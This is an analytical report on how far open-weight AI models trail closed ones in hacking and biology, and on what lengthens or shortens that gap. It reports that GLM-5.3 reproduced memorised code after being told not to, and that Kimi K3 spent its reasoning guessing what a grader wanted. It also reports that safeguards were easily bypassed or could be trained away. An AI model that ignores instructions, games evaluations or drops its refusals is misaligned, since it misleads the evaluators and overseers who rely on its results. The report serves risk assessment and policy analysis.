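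Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, so they were due around 28 August.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives vetted defenders Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
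| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with filters | By 12 June | At most 66 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to selected partners | 14 August | 129 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 28 August | About 143 |

GLM-5.3's weights were released about 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Mythos Preview and less than three months after the public release of Fable 5. Defenders had the full 4.7 months to prepare, but the filters on Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, mattered only from its release until GLM-5.3's weights came out.

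OpenAI also had such a model, GPT-5.5, during those months. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that in a 30 April evaluation on UK AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. CAISI's results were more mixed. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on security puzzles, by 71% to 66%, but scored only 41% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored 57%. Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly in turning a known flaw into a working exploit, so that skill is the most useful one for comparing it with GLM-5.3.

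In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic. GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (about 14%). A difference of six successes could easily be chance. On this task, GLM-5.3 had caught up for practical purposes.

Anthropic had an interest in finding that GLM-5.3 was capable but had weak safeguards. Weak safeguards in a model from Z.ai, a competitor, make Anthropic's own products look better. The model's capability also supports Anthropic's prediction that abilities like Mythos Preview's would spread, which it had used to justify restricting that model. Z.ai had its own reason to make GLM-5.3 look strong, because it wants people to use it. The two companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of the model's ability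 than it might seem.

Their figures are at least consistent with other tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai does not seem to have used a much more generous set-up than CAISI, because its figure for the older GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, while CAISI measured 21% in one assessment and 24% in another with UK AISI.

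Two government institutes also confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's score for developing exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Both findings make the companies' figures more believable, though neither establishes that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

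Z.ai achieved the increase by training GLM-5.2 further rather than building a new model from scratch. It announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2's weights. An open-weight developer can evidently quickly improve one skill a lot by training for it, even while its model's general ability improves more slowly.

### Where GLM-5.3 remained behind

By August, Anthropic had Mythos 5, a stronger model than Mythos Preview and the restricted version of the model it sold to the public as Fable 5. In Z.ai's comparison, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

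GLM-5.3 led on only one of the main hacking tests Z.ai publicised. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error, it scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is best. The test also doesn't cover turning a flaw into control of the target, the stage where Mythos 5 had its largest lead.

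GLM-5.3 was also weak at long attacks. Irregular tested it on thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring several dependent stages. It completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models. Closed models began making similar progress on these tests with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

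This helps explain how GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at browser exploits after 4.7 months while Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind. An index that combines many tests gives less weight to the skill in which a model is strongest. The shorter lag applies to a misuser who only needs browser exploits, while someone who wants a model to carry out a complete intrusion by itself would have to wait longer.

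The open-weight models' own refusals add almost nothing to these waits. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused during ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's requests, so the testers tried again. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these testers needed to retrain a model to get its help.

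### Memorised code and broken rules

Some of GLM-5.3's success may come from memorized code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Because these programs are public, the model may have been trained on the original code, and recalling it would make a planted flaw easier to spot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found.

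That test did not forbid using memory, but in a separate test Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A tester who checked only the answers would have missed this and overrated the model's ability to analyse unfamiliar code. Failing to follow instructions also makes GLM-5.3 less dependable, including for criminals, whose restrictions it may also ignore.

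Memorised code affects estimates of the lag less than estimates of absolute ability. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so removing it would probably lower scores for both open and closed models. The lag would change only if one group relied on it more. But when a flaw is undiscovered, there is no corrected version of the code to memorise, so scores on planted flaws may exaggerate how much any of these models would help an attacker find new ones.

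In experiments for Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 also compromised six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 worth of computing for an attack (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It worked from fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users, so it did not have to discover the flaws. The fixes were probably too recent for the model to have memorised, so the result is better evidence of practical ability than a high score on an old benchmark.

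## The lag in biological capability

Public test scores suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by three months to a year. That range is much wider than the one for hacking, and the biology tests are a poorer guide to real danger than the hacking tests.

Testers can run a whole hacking attack on a simulated network, but they cannot safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. They have to use substitutes, such as exam questions, design tasks on a computer, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

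Many of the exam questions have become too easy to separate strong models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions that CAISI gave it, and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, although Opus was clearly stronger at software and hacking. The main exception Epoch AI named is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical virology lab problems and leaves out openly hazardous material.

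Secrecy also makes comparison harder. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports models' scores on three computer-based biology tasks but withholds the instructions for the most sensitive one. CAISI keeps its questions on sensitive biology private. In June 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the VCT, opened a public dashboard with a biology index built like the ECI. Researchers could use the index to calculate a lag the same way as for general ability.

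### From the first stronger safeguards to matching open weights

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards aimed at biological and similar weapons, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biological capability when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Both companies acted as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models could give a novice serious help towards a weapon, though neither had shown this. The dates therefore mark when developers began to worry, which may be before the danger began.

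The best-documented closed model from those months is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Many open-weight models can't read the images in some of the questions, so the fairest comparison with them uses only the text questions. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that o3 also did about twice as well as the experts on these.

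Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the corresponding scores for open-weight models. The company tested its Beam model and 12 others on the 107 text questions in a newer version of the VCT. Kimi K2.6 scored 50.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, roughly two and a half times the experts' 21.1%. Both came out in April 2026, so open-weight models had passed o3's level by then at the latest. That was a year after o3, 11 months after Opus 4 and nine months after ChatGPT agent.

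The true lag could be much shorter, because Reflection AI tested few models from before 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025, less than four months after o3's release, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a biology troubleshooting test.

However, o3's score is not a danger threshold, since OpenAI released o3 without treating it as "High". TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an unofficial collection of scores, lists o3 at 44% and Claude Opus 4.1, the August 2025 update of Opus 4, at 43%. The two models came under different safeguards despite nearly equal scores, so an open-weight model that reaches 44% has not necessarily crossed either company's line. ChatGPT agent could also browse the web and run programs, which a set of questions doesn't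 measure.

Liu and colleagues tested Opus 4 in the same set-up as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released eight months later. On a design task, Kimi K2.5 scored 75% and Opus 4 scored 71%, but Opus 4 refused more than half of its attempts, and its score covers only the rest. On writing code for a laboratory robot, where Opus 4 refused nothing, it scored 93% and Kimi K2.5 scored 73%. Each model had only ten attempts, so this gap is uncertain. On the most sensitive task, Opus 4 refused over 90% of attempts, too many to compare the models.

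Refusals are a general problem for measuring the lag in biology, because the safeguards that mark the start of the period also hide how capable the closed model was. Opus 4, for example, refused over 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work of particular concern to biosecurity experts.

### Catching up with the closed models of 2026

More recent models allow a cleaner comparison. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters turned off, and the model refused few of the exam questions. Reflection AI later gave the open-weight models three of the same text-only tests. The table combines these scores with the older comparison against o3. Each lag ends with the first open-weight model known to have matched the closed one in Reflection AI's tests.

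| Test | Closed model | Best evidence of an open-weight match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text questions | o3, April 2025, about twice the experts' score | Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | At most 12 months |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026, 56.2% | Kimi K3, July 2026, 59.3% | About 3 months |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026, 64.7% | None by November 2026; Beam was closest with 61% | More than 6 months |
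| World-Class Biology | GPT-5.5, April 2026, 53.2% | None by November 2026; Kimi K3 was closest with 47.9% | More than 6 months |

The lag is shortest on routine laboratory knowledge and longer on the two more specialised tests. World-Class Biology requires written answers to research problems that only a few experts could solve, so training on similar questions probably helps least on this test.

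On that test the lag may be close to a year. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 56.2% on the questions it answered, and no open-weight model in Reflection AI's tests had reached that level 11 months later. But GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions. If it had answered all of those wrong, its score would have been about 47%, which Kimi K3 matched after a little over seven months.

Differences of a few points are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. SecureBio and Reflection AI ran the models separately, and Reflection AI used three open-weight models to grade the written answers. SecureBio's own figures for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology range from 53% for the pre-release version to the roughly 59% implied by its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Reflection AI used a July 2026 edition of the pathogen test, released after SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5.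 The company also had a reason to present other open-weight models as capable, since it argued that releasing Beam would add little to what people could already download.

Meanwhile, closed models kept improving. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to selected organisations in June 2026, scored 68% on World-Class Biology. Five months later, the best open-weight score was still 20 percentage points lower.

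### GLM-5.2 and its successors

Two outside assessments of GLM-5.2 in 2026 covered biology. The Next Web reports that SaferAI placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which were useful for both research and misuse. Reflection AI's figures are also consistent with a short lag. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% on the pathogen test, four points below GPT-5.5, and 56.4% on the VCT's text questions, the highest of the 13 open-weight models.

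CAISI tested how readily models answer sensitive biology questions but did not check whether the answers were correct, so its results cannot be used to estimate the lag in biological capability. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The results show that many users would get an answer from GLM-5.2 without first having to remove its refusals.

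Most other open-weight models are also permissive. Reflection AI tested 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a public model should refuse. Beam refused 65% and one other model refused 77%, but ten of the 13, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, refused 36% or fewer. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, about the same as Beam, and the best closed models refused over 90%. Anyone who downloads Beam can train it to stop refusing.

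GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but it does not seem to have improved as much in biology. It scored 37.5% on World-Class Biology, ten percentage points below Kimi K3, which came out a month earlier. This fits with Z.ai having trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws.

GLM-5.3 also trailed the strongest closed models in ordinary biomedical research. In *BioStudyBench* (2026), models analysed data from published studies to answer 25 research questions. GLM-5.3 passed 81% of the tasks, the best open-weight result, compared with 95% for GPT-6 Astra and 93% for Claude Opus 5.5.

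LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Kimi K3 performed close to Opus 4.6 on nearly all of the company's biology tests, which implies a lag of five to six months. LatchBio also noticed that much of Kimi K3's reasoning went to guessing what a grader would want, even when there was no grader. A model that does this may do better on tests than in a real laboratory. Reflection AI's comparison does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November.

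### Test scores and the ability to cause harm

Even among open-weight models, high scores on questions do not reliably carry over to other tasks. Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test but ranked eleventh of 13 on both of the computer-based tasks that Reflection AI took from *ABC-Bench*. It often found a good solution in one of three attempts, but not consistently. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one would have trouble misusing such a model.

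People must also be able to act on what a model tells them. Laboratory work takes manual skill, equipment, materials and the experience to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with such work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some without. The researchers registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

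The AI models of the time did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the tasks, although novices who had them got somewhat further. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. A smaller trial with ten novices, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), also found a benefit too small to distinguish from chance.

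Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models did better than a control group on seven of eight biology benchmarks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. Novices with model access also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so much of the gain probably came from passing on the models' answers, which is much less useful in a laboratory than in an exam.

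The laboratory trial used models from the same period as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, which open-weight models had matched on the VCT by April 2026. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much novices would gain from the open-weight models of that spring, and the best estimate is a modest amount. It does not reliably show how much novices would gain from the stronger models released since, or how much people with scientific training would gain, because they can ask better questions and recognise mistakes.

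Reflection AI ran a newer trial that tested only written plans. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a dangerous project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans with a marking scheme that several specialists had helped write. Eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI. The company's summary also understates the importance of the single high score, since biosecurity experts fear rare successes.

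Automation may reduce the need for manual skill. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the code for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure, while a person loaded the code and passed any error messages back to the model. All three runs worked, a higher success rate than in the computer simulation of the same task. The procedure was harmless and the human assistant had a working laboratory, so this was far from a test of misuse. But o4-mini was more than a year old when Liu and colleagues published the result. A misuser with similar equipment would need less manual skill than the novices in the 2025 trial did.

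## What makes the lag longer or shorter

Open-weight developers catch up because training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, and because they can learn from the closed models ahead of them. A shortage of computing power slows them down. If closed developers keep their best models private, their actual lead can be longer than the measured lag.

### Falling training costs

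Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to cheaper chips and better algorithms. The computing that AI chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image classification every nine months. GPT-3, a language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. In both cases the cost halved roughly every six or seven months.

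Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Developers also get more performance from a given budget each year, so the richest can keep moving ahead (the performance effect).

Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of capability halves every six months. In January, a leader spends $1 billion on a model with a new hacking skill. A follower with $250 million can't afford to match that skill until the next January, when the cost has fallen to $250 million. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $4 billion a year earlier. The follower is still a year behind, but someone who needs only the original skill for misuse can now get it from the follower's model.

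Budgets also grow. If both developers double their spending every year, the follower catches up after eight months, when the cost has fallen to about $400 million and the follower's budget has risen to the same amount. The lag then depends on how much more the leader spends.

| Leader's budget compared with the follower's | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months |
| 4 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 13 months |
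| 20 times | 17 months |

Each doubling of the budget ratio adds four months to the lag. This simple model ignores training time and assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. It also assumes that more spending always increases ability, but some tasks have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once a leader reaches a ceiling, followers can catch up completely.

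### The shortage of computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the example above, a tenfold difference gives a lag of 13 months, about twice as long as most of the measured lags. To cut the lag to six months, the follower would have to use its computing about three and a half times as efficiently as the leader. The growth rates in the example are too rough for a real estimate, but falling costs alone probably don't explain how closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

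American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, help keep Chinese models behind American ones. Chinese chipmakers are behind too. Epoch AI thinks these limits make the gap unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Chinese developers can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computers through cloud companies.

A developer can't avoid most of this cost by copying a finished design, because AI companies use most of their computing for experiments rather than the final training run. There is good evidence that computing affects the lag, but less evidence on how many months a given shortage adds. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for o1, although Epoch AI's figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI thinks, with little confidence, that the overall difference in computing has stayed about the same over time,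 which would fit with a fairly steady lag.

### Post-training

A developer can also improve a model it already has. A language model starts as a base model trained on enormous amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a computer or another model checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

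GLM-5.3 is an example of how much post-training can improve a model. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. On ExploitGym, with a two-hour limit per task, the number of exploits rose from 29 to 105 out of 869. The score rose from 46% to 67% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, but only from 55% to 63% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. These are Z.ai's own measurements, but outside testers also found a large improvement in hacking.

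The largest gain was in hacking, a skill that a computer can check automatically. Reinforcement learning works best on such skills. In biology, where checking an answer may take a laboratory, GLM-5.3 stayed behind Kimi K3. Post-training can therefore shorten the lag in hacking without shortening it for every dangerous skill. Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than it expected, so an open-weight developer may catch up in a dangerous skill partly by accident, while trying to make its model better at programming.

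Like GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved through new post-training on an unchanged architecture, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training lets followers respond quickly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it doesn't favour them in the long run because the leaders use the same methods with more computing power.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In the original technique, the model being trained also learned the probability the stronger model gave to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies don't reveal enough of these probabilities through their APIs, so rivals can copy only the text. The stronger model can also grade the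 weaker one's answers or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which the leading American companies' terms of service forbid.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the exchanges to these developers through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

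OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek in a letter to Congress that month. In April, the White House told federal agencies that foreign groups, mostly Chinese, were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns (Defense One, *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*, 2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

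A Moonshot employee mocked the idea that the company could have trained Kimi K3 in the 15 days between Fable 5's release on 1 July and K3's launch. Other critics said that Kratsios had given no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's outputs (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing argument is weaker than it sounds because Fable 5 had already been public briefly in June, before Anthropic restored it on 1 July. Two weeks is also far too short to train a large model from scratch, but it might be long enough to add some of Fable's outputs to the last stages of training.

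China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, though *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) does not give the evidence for the charge. Some evidence comes from outside the companies. According to The Stack, a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions suggests that Moonshot may have obtained the hidden reasoning of leading American models, and it also implicates GLM-5.2.

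Some Chinese developers very probably distilled American models. Anthropic's account of this is detailed, but outsiders can't check its data, and the company has a commercial interest in making the accusation. Anthropic also supports export controls, and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. Its account doesn't show how much distillation helped the developers.

### How much distillation explains

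Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, has pointed out that nobody has a good measurement of how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. The available estimates are indirect.

Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens in the stage where such data would be most useful. The Claude data could therefore have meaningfully improved MiniMax's and Moonshot's models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much.

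Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less computing, but not ten times less. That would cut the 13-month lag in the earlier example to about six months. The estimate relies on a few comparisons, and the results vary widely by skill. Narrow skills are easier to transfer than broad knowledge. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%.

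Distillation can do less for a model trained with reinforcement learning, because the model learns mainly from its own attempts. A teacher's answers can give it a better start, but the developer still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the computing. DeepSeek also showed that this start isn't essential when it trained an early version of R1 to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked examples.

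A distilled model can even outperform its teacher. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested GLM-5.1 on ten private hacking scenarios based on real vulnerabilities. It did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model that its developer, Z.ai, allegedly distilled. Z.ai couldn't have prepared for private scenarios, so the result is evidence against the White House's claim that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. However, ten scenarios are a small sample, and newer closed models still beat GLM-5.1.

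GLM-5.3's progress in hacking is also hard to attribute mainly to distillation. It nearly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits within five months, even though Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Z.ai could have distilled general programming skill from public models, but those models' filters blocked much of the work on exploits. Z.ai's own reinforcement learning is a likelier source of GLM-5.3's skill at exploits.

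Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the lag somewhat, and more for some developers than others. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology, argues that independent Chinese companies distil because they lack good data, whereas AI teams inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. However, Caixin Global (2026) lists Alibaba, a large technology company, among those accused of distillation. Distillation would also be difficult to stop. Anthropic describes resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replace any it bans, with one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Interconnects argues that restricting chip sales would have much more effect.

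### Published research and stolen weights

Rival developers can learn from a closed model without using its outputs, because just knowing that something is possible shows them where to put their effort. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months, despite limited public information.

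This shortens the lag but doesn't eliminate it, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would keep improving. Leaders can also read open-weight developers' published research while revealing less of their own. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Chinese developers, by contrast, often build on one another's published work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, considers this an advantage that American companies can't easily copy.

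Someone who stole a closed model's weights wouldn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. If the thief published the weights, the lag for that model would end immediately. A government or criminal group would have good reason to keep them secret, and then the measured lag wouldn't change even though one dangerous misuser already had the model. The accusations against Moonshot concern outputs, not stolen weights.

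### Models that developers keep private

A closed developer can slow its followers by not releasing its best model. They can't distil the model or study how it behaves, and they may not know it exists. Meanwhile, the developer can use it to produce training data for its next public model.

Keeping a finished model private for longer can increase the true lag without changing the measured lag, which starts only when the closed model is released. In the hypothetical case below, the developer releases its first model a month after finishing it. It keeps the second, more advanced model private for five months, and open-weight developers take longer to match it.

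| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer finishes training | January | January of the next year |
| Public release | February | June |
| Matching open weights | August | December |
| Measured lag | 6 months | 6 months |
| True lag | 7 months | 11 months |

The measured lag is the same for both models, but the true lag is four months longer for the second. A misuser outside the company can't use the second model's capability for 11 months, and this depends on the public version's safeguards only in the last six.

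It isn't clear that this is already happening on a large scale. The delay between training and release was longer for GPT-4 than for the model behind Fable 5, so released models show no sign of a steady increase. Models that are never released have no public record to measure from.

### Whether the lag will grow or shrink

A measured lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. One can instead forecast how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. It can be longer than the measured lag if the leader has just made an unusually large jump.

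Computing power is the best reason to expect the lag to grow. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy. In the simple model above, increasing the leader's spending advantage from tenfold to twentyfold would add four months to the lag. Leading companies can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thought in April that this effect was still small but would probably grow within a few years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese models may be widening. The lag would also grow if leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models.

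A new training method could also widen the gap for a while. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer takes the lead with a new method and others then reproduce it. On their scale, the first strong open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, started 12 points behind o1-preview, while Llama 2 had been 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo in the previous era. If that pattern continues, a new method would still give its inventor a lead, but a smaller one.

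The evidence that the lag is shrinking is strongest in hacking, because GLM-5.3 improved so much in two months without a new base model. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at browser exploits sooner than that, although Epoch AI's broader hacking index still gives a lag within Amodei's range. Axios also notes that Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks ten weeks after Amodei spoke, but this is little evidence against his estimate because Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general work.

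A forecast by Tang also supports the case for a shrinking lag. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that he expected Z.ai to have an open-weight rival to Fable before the end of the year. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 largely achieved this for ordinary work in August. It scored 1,769 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, against 1,743 for Fable 5, and 67% on DeepSWE against Fable 5's 70%. It remained far behind Anthropic's best model at developing exploits.

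In February, Lambert thought open-weight models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. That is still a reasonable forecast for general ability, since closed developers' greater computing power lengthens the lag while distillation, shared research and quick post-training shorten it. The lag is more likely to shrink in skills such as exploit development, where a computer can check each attempt and a developer can train for the skill directly.

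## How developers justify open releases by what is already available

Developers who publish a capable model's weights often argue that misusers could already get similar help elsewhere. On this view, developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The argument is often sound for a single release, but over many releases it can let risk rise a long way without anyone having to justify the total. This is because each new model becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer decides whether to release.

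### The marginal-risk framework

The argument got its standard form from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They objected that much research on the dangers of open models left out the comparison with other tools. An open model may give accurate information about a pathogen, for example, but so may a web search. They proposed six steps for assessing each kind of misuse:

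1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws, they found a low marginal risk. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully misused open models this way. They found a much higher marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Such images could already be made with Photoshop, but open image models let people without any skill produce them on a laptop or phone, and the defences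 were weak.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make the studies wrong.

Comparing an open release with what is already available is a better way to assess it than asking only whether the model can do something dangerous. The comparison separates kinds of misuse, which matters because the same model may add a lot of risk for one and none for another. It also avoids assuming that closed models are safe, since people may get past their safeguards.

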